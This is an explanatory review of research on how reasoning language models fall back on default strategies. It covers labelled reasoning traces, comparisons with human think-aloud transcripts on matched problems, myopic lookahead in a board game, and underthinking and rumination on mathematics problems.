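# Default strategies in language-model reasoning: what large collections of reasoning traces show on hard tasks

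## What it means for a model to fall back on a default strategy

A language model that writes out its reasoning can, for example, work forward from the facts it has, work backward from the goal, split the problem up, recast it, or guess an answer and check it. A default strategy is the one a model uses most often, whether or not the problem calls for it. The Decoder's news article *New study maps how AI models think* brought the idea to a wider public in November 2025, reporting that language models "rely heavily on simple, default strategies when tasks get harder". The evidence came from 171,485 reasoning traces from 17 models, in which researchers had marked the kinds of thinking that appeared.

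Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) carried out that study in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* and have since revised it heavily. The current version, from 2026, covers 192,212 stretches of reasoning from 18 models. Its main claim about strategy is narrower: models most often start constructing a solution before they have represented the problem by picking out its relevant features and constraints.

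### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model generates text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, is a language model with extra training to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. The reasoning trace is everything the model writes between the question and the final answer. Writing the trace can change the answer, because the answer depends on the text before it.

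Suppose the question is how many matches a knockout tennis tournament with 64 players needs to produce a winner. A trace might run like this (it is invented):

> Let me go round by round. The first round has 32 matches and leaves 32 players. Then 16 matches, then 8, 4, 2, and 1 for the final. 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 61. Wait, let me add that again. 32 and 16 make 48, plus 8 is 56, plus 4 is 60, plus 2 is 62, plus 1 is 63. So 63 matches.

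Most of this is forward chaining, which means reasoning step by step from the given facts towards the goal. The second addition is verification, which means checking a particular step. Li and colleagues call these cognitive elements and list 28 of them, including general properties of sound reasoning such as logical coherence.

A quicker way to get 63 is to notice that every match eliminates one player and 63 players have to be eliminated. Li and colleagues call this representational restructuring, which means reformulating a problem so that the answer is easier to see. The trace shows no sign of it, but one trace is not enough to conclude that counting round by round is this model's default. A default is about how often the model uses a strategy, so identifying one takes many traces, including traces on problems where counting step by step is a poor fit.

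### What "default" can mean

Saying that a model falls back on a "default strategy" can mean that it uses fewer kinds of reasoning move, that it starts every problem the same way, or that it follows a surface cue instead of working the problem out. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each requires different evidence.

Falling back on a default strategy can mean using fewer kinds of reasoning moves as problems get harder. On a textbook physics problem, a model might split the problem into parts, work back from the quantity it wants and check the units, while on a question about health-care reform it mostly writes one inference after another. The Decoder described roughly this pattern: a fairly diverse set of moves on classic maths problems, and linear step-by-step processing on open-ended cases and moral dilemmas. The claim would be wrong if the number of different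 moves per trace held steady or rose as problems got harder. A long trace has more room for any given move than a short one, so Li and colleagues divide each trace's contribution by the logarithm of its length. In the current version of their paper, people also use fewer kinds of moves as problems become ill-defined, so at least part of the drop may come from the problems rather than from the models.

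A model that opens every problem in the same way might treat a dispute between neighbours over a hedge like a question about two trains, taking the first stated fact and deriving things from it. The better opening depends on the problem. On dilemmas, Li and colleagues report that successful traces begin by isolating the competing positions, then generate possible resolutions, then follow each one to its consequences. One can test the claim that a model always opens the same way by sorting its traces by type of problem and comparing their first moves. If the openings change with the type of problem, the claim is false, even if the rest of each trace is monotonous. A model could also open every problem identically and then vary its approach widely. Li and colleagues identify the typical opening of a set of traces as the element that most often comes first, which requires only a plurality, so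 a great many traces may open in some other way.

The claim about surface cues concerns why the model makes a move, not which move it makes. For example, in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) gave language models short arithmetic stories. In one, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The question is how many apples Judy has. The solution goes from Peggy (5) to Walter (7) to Judy (9), and the mother is irrelevant. But her description and the question both contain the name "Judy", so a model that chooses its next step by matching words will tend to choose the step about the mother.

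The claim that a cue triggers a default strategy would be refuted if the reasoning stayed the same when the cue changed and the problem did not. Aoki and colleagues tested this by adding one irrelevant premise to each problem, either a neutral one or one that shared a name with the question. On problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM 2 mentioned the neutral premise in 18.4% of cases and the name-sharing one in 57.9%. For GPT-4 the figures were 21.1% and 35.5%. On a set of artificial problems, however, GPT-4 almost never mentioned either premise, and GPT-3.5 mentioned the name-sharing one slightly less often than the neutral one.

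In a further experiment, Aoki and colleagues wrote the correct beginning of a five-step solution for the model and checked whether it next picked the right premise or a tempting wrong one. The models, most clearly PaLM 2 and GPT-4, picked the wrong one more often when more steps remained before the answer. Of the results here, this is the closest to "falling back" on a cue when the task is demanding. However, all four models tested are old, and none is a reasoning model in the present sense; they worked step by step because the prompt showed them how. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026, though it shows clearly what cue-following looks like.

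It also shows a limit of counting moves. A trace that detours to compute the mother's apples is still valid forward chaining, so an annotator would give it the same label as a trace that went straight to Walter. That label wouldn't record the name that led the model off course.

### What "heuristic" means

Writers on this subject often call default strategies heuristics, a confusing term because psychologists and mathematicians have used it to mean quite different things.

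The sense with the worst reputation goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Tversky and Kahneman argued there that people reduce the hard task of judging probabilities to simpler operations, which are "quite useful" but sometimes produce "severe and systematic errors". Their opening example is that people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This is sensible because farther objects in any one scene look less sharp, but it leads people to overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them in very clear air.

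One of their experiments is worth following in detail, because it shows how to catch a rule of thumb from answers alone. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some heard that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the numbers were the other way round. The sketch itself carries the same evidential weight in both cases, so by Bayes' rule only the starting odds should differ, and they differ by a factor of

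$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.3/0.7} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 5.44.$$

The odds on "engineer" should therefore have been more than five times as high in the group with more engineers, but participants gave essentially the same probabilities in both cases. Without a sketch, they used the group sizes correctly, answering 0.7 and 0.3. With one, they judged by resemblance to a stereotype and ignored the group sizes. Tversky and Kahneman thus found that answers stayed the same despite a change that should have mattered, whereas Aoki and colleagues found that answers often shifted after a change that should not have.

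A more forgiving sense treats heuristics as a reasonable way to save effort. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) asks how a mind chooses among several heuristics. In its model, people learn to predict how well each strategy will perform, and choose the one that best balances performance against time and effort. A quick method that is right nine times in ten can then be a better choice than a slow one that is always right, if the stakes are low and time is short. The heuristics remain fallible, but Lieder and Griffiths conclude that people learn to use them better with experience.

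Choosing a strategy also takes effort. In *Strategy selection in complex tasks*, Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum point out that how people build simplifying strategies remains an open question, especially when evaluating the candidates itself takes a lot of effort. In those cases, a default that skips the evaluation may be more efficient, which is a strong argument for having one.

Mathematicians know the word "heuristic" from George Pólya, whose *How to Solve It* (1945) teaches techniques for finding a solution, such as drawing a figure, solving a simpler version first, or working backwards from what you want to find. In this sense, a good problem-solver has many heuristics. Several of the elements that Li and colleagues label, including backward chaining and restructuring, would fit in Pólya's book. Saying that a model "relied on heuristics" is therefore a criticism in Tversky and Kahneman's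 sense of the word but close to praise in Pólya's.

Using a default strategy is a fault only if the model could have carried out another strategy that would have done better. With 64 players, counting round by round works fine. With 1,000 players, counting takes more care because 125 are left after the third round and someone has to sit out, while subtracting one still gives 999 immediately. Counting is then a fault if the model could have found the subtraction, but otherwise it may be the best method the model has.

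A trace records only the strategy that the model used, so it can't show whether the model could have used a better one. The natural test is to tell the model to use a different strategy and see whether its accuracy improves. In the current version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that when they did this, the strongest models became more accurate on ill-structured problems, while weaker models became less accurate. We would expect this result if only some of the models were able to use the better strategy.

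### Hard problems and ill-structured problems

The phrase "when tasks get harder" also conflates difficulty with ambiguity. The Decoder used it in the summary of its article, but the body describes a pattern that appears as tasks become more ambiguous.

The standard way to separate a problem's difficulty from its structure comes from research on teaching. *Toward a design theory of problem solving* (Jonassen, 2000) distinguishes problems by their structuredness, complexity and dependence on a particular domain. According to a summary on Pressbooks, Jonassen collected hundreds of problems and sorted them repeatedly until he arrived at eleven types, which range from well-structured to ill-structured. A well-structured problem has a clear goal, a known route to it and a predictable outcome, while an ill-structured one has unclear goals and several defensible answers. Difficulty, according to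 the same summary, depends on complexity, which is separate from structuredness.

Li and colleagues took over most of this typology. Three of its types show the range:

- An algorithmic problem asks for a fixed procedure, which EduTechWiki's *Problem solving* describes as a process that the solver applies to similar sets of variables. Converting 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius is one: subtract 32, multiply by 5/9, and the answer is 37.
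- In a diagnosis-solution problem the solver has to find out what is wrong and then choose among remedies. A patient has had a dry cough since starting a new blood-pressure tablet. The tablet is a plausible cause, though not the only one, and the doctor must weigh changing the drug against other options and watch what happens.
- A dilemma sets contradictory positions against each other and has no clearly satisfactory solution. Should a hospital give its last intensive-care bed to the patient who arrived first or to the one more likely to survive?

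Difficulty is separate from these distinctions. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand is an algorithmic problem, but a laborious one. A problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad defeats most people who attempt it, yet it belongs at the well-structured end because its goal is exact and a competent marker can tell a correct proof from a faulty one, even though the contestant hardly has "a known route" to follow. Whether to tell a friend that you dislike the jumper she knitted for you is a dilemma because honesty and kindness conflict, but almost anyone can give a sensible answer in under a minute.

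In the current version of the 28-element study, Li and colleagues report average accuracy across models of 62.4% on well-structured problems, 51.7% on intermediate ones and 57.5% on ill-structured ones. If low accuracy indicates difficulty, the intermediate problems are the hardest. But this comparison is unreliable because the problems were not all graded against the same standard. When a problem had a checkable answer, another language model compared the response with the known solution. Otherwise, it compared the response with one written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a score on a dilemma partly measures agreement with Claude.

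A change in strategy between algorithmic problems and dilemmas is therefore evidence about how a problem's structure affects the strategy models use. It doesn't show what the same models do when a problem gets harder but keeps its structure. Testing that requires experiments that make a single puzzle larger without changing its rules.

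## How people thinking aloud compare

Comparing models with people working on the same problems helps separate a model's habits from what the problems demand. In the first version of the 28-element study, Li and colleagues reported that people nest ideas in hierarchies and monitor their own thinking, while models rely on "shallow forward chaining", especially on ill-structured problems. The current version has a far larger human sample, and much of that difference no longer appears.

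### From 54 recordings to 1,346

The human evidence in both versions consists of think-aloud traces, which are transcripts of people saying what they are thinking as they solve a problem. For the first version, 18 people produced 54 traces on a small subset of the problems that the models also solved. They could search the web or take notes as long as they said what they were doing. Li and colleagues described these traces as qualitative reference points and not as a full human benchmark, but they put that caveat in the methods section and wrote of "systematic structural differences" in the abstract. In the current version, the recordings from the 18 people serve only as a pilot for developing the labelling instructions.

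For the new comparison, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems and recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. The problems were of three kinds: ten story problems (well-structured), ten diagnosis-solution problems (intermediate) and ten case analyses (ill-structured), which involve several parties and have no clearly defined goal. Each person solved 5.7 problems on average. After removing 19 transcripts that contained no attempt at reasoning, the researchers had 1,346 traces from 236 people. They compared these with 450 model traces, one from each of 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on every problem. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled both groups, giving each of the 28 elements a 0 if it was absent from a trace, a 1 if it was partly present and a 2 if it was clearly present.

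In one diagnosis-solution problem, you feel disconnected from a close friend who takes a day or two to answer your texts but is engaged in person and active on social media. The task is to work out what is happening and what to do. One participant, in 285 words, attributed the slow replies to different communication styles rather than a lack of care, and added that quick replies matter to them as reassurance. The participant would raise the matter honestly and calmly and, if the hurt continued, consider whether the friendship met their emotional needs. Olmo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, produced a 744-word trace that opens with a statement of the task, breaks down "the situation the user described", singles out the gap between the friend's behaviour in person and by text, and reaches the same diagnosis.

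The participant's remark about reassurance is labeled "self-awareness", which the study defines as assessing one's own knowledge, one's capabilities and whether the task is solvable. But the remark is about feelings, not any of these. The problem addresses its reader as "you", so a person can step into the role, while the model treated "you" as a user who wanted advice. Some of what looks like human self-monitoring may come from this difference in role.

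### Who uses more of what

Every element in the human traces also appears in the model traces. After an adjustment for length, models score higher on 25 of the 28 elements, including sequential organisation (putting steps in an order that matters), where they score 67% higher. People score 21.6% higher on context awareness and 7.5% higher on self-awareness. The remaining element, spatial organisation, is close to zero in both groups.

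These averages mix successful and failed traces in very different proportions. GPT-4.1 judged 836 of the human answers incorrect and 507 correct, with three undecided. The models did much better, as one can work out from their verification scores, which average 0.79 in correct traces, 0.21 in incorrect ones and 0.67 overall. If $p$ is the share of correct traces, then

$$0.79p + 0.21(1-p) = 0.67, \qquad p \approx 0.79.$$

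So roughly four in five model traces led to an answer that the judge accepted, against fewer than two in five human ones. Comparing only the correct traces changes the picture considerably:

| Mean score (0 to 2, adjusted for length) | People, all | Models, all | People, correct | Models, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Sequential organisation | 1.09 | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.89 |
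| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Context awareness | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The models' lead in forward chaining shrinks from 0.58 to 0.16, and people go from leading in self-awareness to trailing slightly. This is only a rough check, because the correct traces may also come from a different mix of problems. But it suggests that a good part of the apparent difference between people and models comes from whether the attempts succeeded.

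### People narrow too

Both people and models use a smaller repertoire on ill-structured problems. Between the story problems and the case analyses, the number of elements per trace falls by 41% in people and by 26% in models, and both groups use less forward chaining and sequential organisation.

Whether traces on the case analyses show a narrower set of elements depends on the threshold for counting an element as present. The percentages appear to count only elements that are clearly present (a score of 2). Li and colleagues also report how each element's average score changes between the two types of problem, and that average gives credit for partial presence. Summed over all 28 elements, the average scores rise by about 4.6 points per trace in people and 3.2 in models. Traces on the case analyses therefore show fewer elements clearly and more of them partially.

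The two groups differ more in which elements they keep. Goal management (setting goals and keeping track of them) rises by 0.09 in people on ill-structured problems and falls by 0.39 in models, while self-awareness rises by 0.11 in people and falls by 0.16 in models. A regression that allows for differences between individual problems and between individual reasoners gives nearly the same values, shown here with four related elements:

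| Change from story problems to case analyses | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation (judging overall progress) | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Strategy selection | +0.52 | +0.67 |
| Context awareness | +0.66 | +0.79 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people monitor their reasoning more when a problem is uncertain, whereas models monitor theirs when an answer can be checked. They suspect training is the reason. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding answers that match a known solution, and rechecking helps more with a sum that can be recomputed than with a question such as how a school should handle a complaint.

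The evidence is stronger for the part of this conclusion about models. The human increases are about a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 2, while the models' drops in verification and evaluation are several times as large and differ from the human changes by far more than chance would explain. However, people's verification scores average 0.41 across all 30 problems, against 0.67 for models, so people's lower starting point partly explains the difference in the size of the drop.

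"Monitoring" here also means only checking steps, judging progress, keeping track of goals and assessing one's own limits. Models drop these, but not metacognitive control as a whole, which also covers choosing and adjusting one's way of reasoning. The study counts goal management, strategy selection and context awareness as metacognitive controls, and the last two rise on case analyses, somewhat more in models than in people.

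The matched problems also bear on the study's main claim, that models start constructing a solution before they have represented the problem. Li and colleagues summarise the usual order of elements in a set of traces as a reasoning topology, a graph of up to seven elements. On the ten case analyses, the typical human and model topologies share five of their seven elements, and neither includes forward chaining. The typical model topology also shares six of its seven elements with the one most associated with success. In the much larger model-only collection, models tend to open with forward chaining on algorithmic and diagnosis-solution problems, but the ten case analyses show no sign of this habit.

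One shouldn't read too much into this agreement, because both typical topologies begin with logical coherence, which is a property of reasoning rather than a step anyone takes first. The label also often covers almost the same text as several other labels.

### How failure shows

In both groups, correct traces contain more elements than incorrect ones, and largely the same elements best separate the two: forward chaining (reasoning step by step from the facts), selective attention (picking out the relevant features of a problem and setting the rest aside), decomposition (splitting a problem into parts) and compositionality (building complex ideas out of simpler ones). In people, forward chaining shows the largest gap, scoring 1.64 in correct traces and 0.78 in incorrect ones. This result is hard to square with the first version's description of forward chaining as shallow, although a third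 of the problems were story problems, which suit that approach.

People and models differ most clearly in logical coherence. The coherence score falls from 1.81 in correct human traces to 1.02 in incorrect ones, while in models it falls by only 0.18, from 1.94. When a person's reasoning fails, the transcript tends to become incoherent too, but a model's trace usually still reads smoothly. Li and colleagues suggest that models may produce locally consistent text by default, whether or not the underlying reasoning is sound. If so, a coherent trace may reassure readers even though it is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

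A small study of chemistry students also supports the idea. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks that ten students made while working through problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and supply the student's next remark, then measured how close in meaning the model's remark and the student's actual one were to what came before. On a scale where identical meanings score 1, the model's remarks were closer than the students' by 0.22 when the prompt included only the previous remark, and by 0.44 when it also included the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback. After one student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 continued with a multi-step solution of the whole problem.

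The same model also overestimated how often the students would get the next step right. Its predicted success rate was 0.33 too high on average with the short prompt, and 0.47 too high when the prompt included more information about the student's situation.

GPT-4.1 was imitating somebody else rather than solving the problem itself, so these are not reasoning traces in the sense used here. Also, a continuation that restates the problem will score as close to it, and students with the problem on their screen have no need to restate it. Still, Borchers and colleagues found the same pattern with a second model, WizardLM-2-7B, and an instruction to think like a novice did not remove it.

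The scoring scale may explain part of the gap in coherence. On the case analyses, GPT-4.1 marked logical coherence as clearly present in 99% of model traces and 54% of human ones, so the label can't distinguish good model traces from bad ones. A finer scale than 0, 1 or 2 might show that failed model traces are less coherent than successful ones. Among the human traces on the same problems, coherence was strongly associated with a correct answer, so mixing easy and open-ended problems doesn't fully explain the human result.

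Li and colleagues report that verification is 71% lower in incorrect model traces than in correct ones, and evaluation is 44% lower. These percentages apparently compare each element's share of everything labelled in the trace. Length-adjusted scores also fall, from 0.79 to 0.21 for verification and from 1.06 to 0.46 for evaluation. Relating concepts to one another, abstraction and fitting the reasoning to the situation make up a larger share of incorrect traces than of correct ones.

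The comparison can't establish that the missing checks caused the errors. Only about 90 of the 450 model traces are incorrect, and they come from 15 models of very different ability. If the weaker models check less, the pooled figures would show this pattern even if checking made no difference within any one model. The type of problem could have the same effect. Verification is 0.76 lower on case analyses than on story problems, a larger gap than the 0.58 between correct and incorrect traces, so if models failed more often on case analyses, that would account for part of the difference.

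Meta-cognitive controls make up 25% of the labelled elements in people's incorrect traces, against 17% in correct ones. Most of the increase comes from self-awareness, in remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." The self-awareness score barely changes (0.88 in incorrect traces, 0.82 in correct ones), so its share grows mainly because forward chaining, coherence and other elements decline. A larger share of talk about one's own thinking is therefore not a sign of better thinking, and can occur because a person is stuck and doing less of the other kinds of reasoning.

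### What speech leaves out

A transcript of someone thinking aloud isn't a complete record of their thoughts. Li and colleagues cite a 1980 work by the psychologists Ericsson and Simon for the point that people leave well-practised steps unsaid. Someone dividing a restaurant bill may say "so that's eighteen each" without mentioning the division or the quick check that the total comes out right. A missing label in a human trace is therefore weak evidence that the person skipped the step, and unsaid steps probably explain some of the models' lead in most elements.

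Comparing how each group changes between types of problem is safer than comparing their levels, because a constant share of unsaid steps would cancel out. However, the share probably varies. Arithmetic is more practised than judging a dispute between colleagues, so people may leave more of their checking unsaid on story problems than on case analyses. Their level of verification, which looks steady, could therefore fall more from story problems to case analyses than the transcripts show.

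Researchers have long disagreed about how far to trust what people say while thinking aloud. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) offers some evidence in favour of trusting it. The paper describes an automated search for mathematical models of how people make decisions. When the search used transcripts as well as behaviour, it produced models that predicted better and had a different structure from those found with behaviour alone. What people say therefore contains information about their thinking that their choices do not, though it may still be an incomplete account.

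Large human samples are also becoming practical. Earlier samples were small because researchers had to transcribe and code speech by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps for 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. Their study has no model traces for comparison, but it shows that human samples can now be larger than the first version's.

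The adjustment for length is a further problem. Li and colleagues multiply each score by $\log 368/\log w$, where $w$ is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median over both groups. On the matched problems, the median model trace has 475 words and the median human trace has 326, so at those lengths the correction lowers model scores by about 4% and raises human scores by about 2%. It removes the effect of length entirely only if scores are proportional to the logarithm of length. The data fit a logarithmic curve better than a straight line, but this doesn't establish proportionality, because a logarithmic curve can also include a constant term.

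Trace length may also reflect how hard a problem is. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes longer traces on everyday reasoning problems that people more often get wrong, even after controlling for problem category. This result compares trace length with people's accuracy, not with anything they said. Still, correcting for length can remove some of the model's response to difficulty along with the wordiness.

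The grading complicates every claim about correct and incorrect human traces. On problems without a checkable answer, a person's response counts as correct only if the judge rates it at least as good as Claude's, so sensible spoken advice, with its hesitations and loose ends, is compared with a composed written reply. Some of the 836 "incorrect" answers may be reasonable but less thorough or less tidy. If the judge favors tidiness, that alone would produce a link between coherence and success in people. The ten story problems have definite answers, so a separate comparison on them would be a more convincing test.

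Li and colleagues wrote the problems so that solving them needs no expertise, which limits what the comparison can show about people. This is fair to the participants but leaves out the setting in which human strategy is likely to be most distinctive. They cite research from 1981 in which experts identified the principles underlying a physics problem before solving it, while novices worked from its surface features. The matched sample can't show how a doctor's first steps on a difficult diagnosis compare with a model's, or how either would handle a dilemma, because it contains no such problems.

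## What other collections of traces show

Other research groups have collected traces and labelled them by sentence, by line of thought, by the moves a model considers in a game, or by the actions it takes on a computer. Their results support the idea that models have habitual ways of working, but not the idea that models use fewer kinds of reasoning move on harder problems, at least in mathematics, where the evidence is best.

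### Olympiad mathematics, sentence by sentence

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is by a different group from the 28-element study. The researchers gave 15 models 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Their method, ThinkARM, assigns exactly one of eight labels to each of the 410,991 sentences in the 1,500 responses. Seven of the labels (read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify and monitor) come from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. The researchers added the eighth, "answer", for the point where a model commits to a result.

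"Analyse" covers work on the structure of the problem, and "implement" covers carrying out a chosen method. "Explore" is for tentative ideas ("maybe there is a symmetry here"), and "monitor" is for remarks on how the work is going ("this is getting messy"). GPT-5 did the labelling, and its labels matched human labels on 86% of the 7,067 sentences that people had also labelled.

Averaged over the reasoning models, the labels come in a regular order. Reading, analysis and planning are most common at the start, where most of the exploration also happens. Implementation peaks in the middle, and verification steadily increases towards the end. This pattern loosely fits the claim that models open every problem in the same way, but an average doesn't show how many individual traces depart from it. The data also cover only mathematics, so they can't show whether the opening changes with the type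 of problem.

Reasoning models differ from other models in more than length. The table shows how some of them divide their tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates one at a time:

| Share of tokens (%) | Analyse | Implement | Explore | Verify | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 9,250 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 25.6 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 12,931 |
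| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13.0 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2,649 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 40.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 690 |

The two rows for Qwen3-32B are the most informative because they come from one model in two modes. With reasoning off, it spends two thirds of its response carrying out a method and almost none looking for one. However, little exploration in the visible text may not mean that the model explored little. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model whose trace is hidden, and exploration makes up only 1% of its visible answers.

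Li, Fan and colleagues also ran four models on 50 school-level word problems from GSM8K, which allows a rough test of whether models use fewer kinds of reasoning on harder problems. For DeepSeek-R1, exploration takes up 6.9% of the trace on these easy problems and 9.2% on the olympiad ones. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, it rises from 3.5% to 11.6%. Verification is less consistent. The same Qwen model spends 56% of its tokens on it for the easy problems and 10.5% for the hard ones. But both reasoning models use all eight kinds of sentence on both sets, so there is no sign that they use fewer kinds when the mathematics gets harder.

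The researchers fitted a regression to 500 traces from five open reasoning models to find out what separates correct traces from incorrect ones. A large share of exploration was the strongest sign of a wrong answer, with a coefficient of −0.54. Moving from exploration to monitoring (+0.41) or fresh analysis (+0.31) was associated with correct answers, while moving straight to verifying (−0.45) or answering (−0.41) was associated with wrong ones. However, the regression doesn't control for problem difficulty, and hard problems are likely to cause both more exploration and more errors, so the result is poor evidence that exploration harms accuracy.

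### Looking ahead in a board game

A trace can contain a sophisticated strategy that the model then does not use. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four-in-a-row. The game was played on a grid of four rows and nine columns, and a piece could go on any empty cell. They analysed 9,696 traces from 14 models, counting GPT-OSS-120B twice because it was run at two effort settings.

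For each trace, GPT-5 listed the moves that the text explicitly considers and arranged them as a tree. The top level contains the candidate moves of the model that wrote the trace, the next level contains the opponent's replies, and the levels continue to alternate between the two players. For example, "If I play (2,4), they can go to (1,3) or (2,2); or I could play (0,3)" becomes two candidates, with two replies under the first. A human annotator also built trees for 140 traces. GPT-5's tree was identical to the annotator's in 75% of cases and typically differed by a single move in the rest.

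The trees are shallow. The longest line in a trace averages between 1.00 and 3.48 moves, depending on the model, with a mean of 1.78 across models. In the hand-built trees, about 70% of the moves are first-level candidates, and the other 30% are replies and later moves. Models that considered more candidates won more games, but looking further ahead made no detectable difference once the number of candidates was controlled for.

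"Myopic" in the title refers to how the models choose among the candidates. Suppose that one candidate makes three in a row, but the trace goes on to find a reply that leaves the opponent winning. A player who uses this lookahead will reject the move, while a myopic player will judge it by how the board looks immediately afterwards. Chen and colleagues expressed the difference with a parameter $\gamma$. If $h(s)$ scores a position by the patterns on the board, the value of a position $s$ in which the opponent is to move is

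$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the positions after the replies that the trace considers. With $\gamma = 1$ the value comes entirely from the end of each line, and with $\gamma = 0$ it ignores everything after the first move. When the researchers fitted $\gamma$ to the moves that each model played, it came out close to zero every time. On turns where the two extremes predicted different moves, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-lookahead rule alone 512 times.

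An experiment on three of the models supports this reading. The researchers deleted parts of a trace, let the model continue from the rest, and recorded whether it chose a different move. Deleting the final decision and all the analysis of the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns for the three models. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences cut these rates to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead too made almost no difference.

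The experiment does not rule out that the deleted lookahead influenced the choice. A paragraph about a move's immediate consequences may have been written after the deeper analysis and may reflect its conclusion. The models also kept their original choice in 40% to 68% of turns when the whole analysis of that move was deleted, so much of the decision may come from the initial survey of the board or from computation that does not appear in the trace.

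Earlier research cited by Chen and colleagues found that people look four to six moves ahead in this game, and further as they gain experience. But that research inferred people's lookahead from the moves they played, while the figures for models count only the lookahead the models wrote down. It is fairer to compare which rule better predicts the moves, and this shows a clear difference. Full lookahead predicts people's moves better than the myopic rule does, and the reverse holds for models. Even this may reflect people's greater experience more than a basic difference between people and models, since people new to a game also search broadly and shallowly. Being myopic may also be sensible for a model that tends to lose track of the board several moves ahead.

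Of the three claims about defaults, this result is closest to the claim that models always proceed in the same way, though it concerns how they decide rather than how they begin. The study didn't vary the difficulty of the positions, so it doesn't show whether models use fewer strategies on harder tasks.

### Giving up too early and going round in circles

Some researchers have found that models switch approaches too often rather than too rarely. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied mainly DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They used Llama-3.3-70B to find phrases such as "alternatively" in each trace and judge which marked a real switch of approach. They call the stretches between these switches "thoughts". Traces for harder problems contained more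 thoughts, and wrong answers contained 418% more switches than correct ones and used 225% more tokens.

Wang and colleagues call this underthinking, meaning that a model drops promising approaches before following them through. In one trace, the model hit on a workable approach within the first 411 tokens, abandoned it, went through 24 more thoughts and guessed an answer after 7,681 tokens. The researchers score such a case by the share of tokens that came after the first correct thought:

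$$1 - \frac{411}{7681} \approx 0.946.$$

DeepSeek-R1's average score across all its wrong answers was 0.37 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 0.65 on the hardest problems in MATH500, another collection. Wrong answers that contain no correct thought count as zero in these averages.

A model might also switch often because it can't find a way to solve the problem, so it matters whether the abandoned thoughts could have led to the correct answer. Two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output were given the correct answer and rated each thought on this. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the highest confidence rating. By this measure, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

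That figure is less impressive than it sounds. In a check on 90 thoughts, the method wrongly accepted 18.2% of the incorrect ones. If it made this mistake independently each time, a response made up of six bad thoughts would still appear to contain a good one with probability

$$1 - 0.818^6 \approx 0.70.$$

Mistakes within one response are probably not independent, which would lower the number. But a response can contain far more than six thoughts, as in the example with 25.

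Models also return to approaches they have already tried. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that DeepSeek-R1 consistently states the goal, breaks the problem down, reaches a provisional solution, and then reconsiders it several times before answering. Early reconsiderations often recast the problem in a new way, but later ones tend to repeat versions the model has already examined, which the researchers call rumination. They also found that each mathematics problem has a best range of trace length, beyond which accuracy falls. The study is good evidence that one model follows a fixed routine, though that routine includes a great deal of checking and doesn't go straight from facts to answer.

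Puzzles allow a stricter test, because a program can check whether an abandoned line of reasoning could still have succeeded. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled three traces per question from Qwen3-8B, a small model released after DeepSeek-R1, on logic-grid puzzles, the Game of 24 and planning problems. A language model translated each step into an operation, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis or closing a branch. A program then built a tree from these operations and checked each step against everything established before it.

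Qwen3-8B abandoned viable branches and repeated itself, but this was rarely what made its answers wrong. Traces that abandoned a viable branch had only 1.07 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with traces of the same length on the same task. Abandoning a branch mostly wasted effort, as the model typically spent about a fifth of the trace elsewhere afterward. Traces that rechecked a result when nothing had changed had 0.37 times the odds of a wrong answer. By contrast, committing to an answer that contradicted the model's own results raised the odds tenfold.

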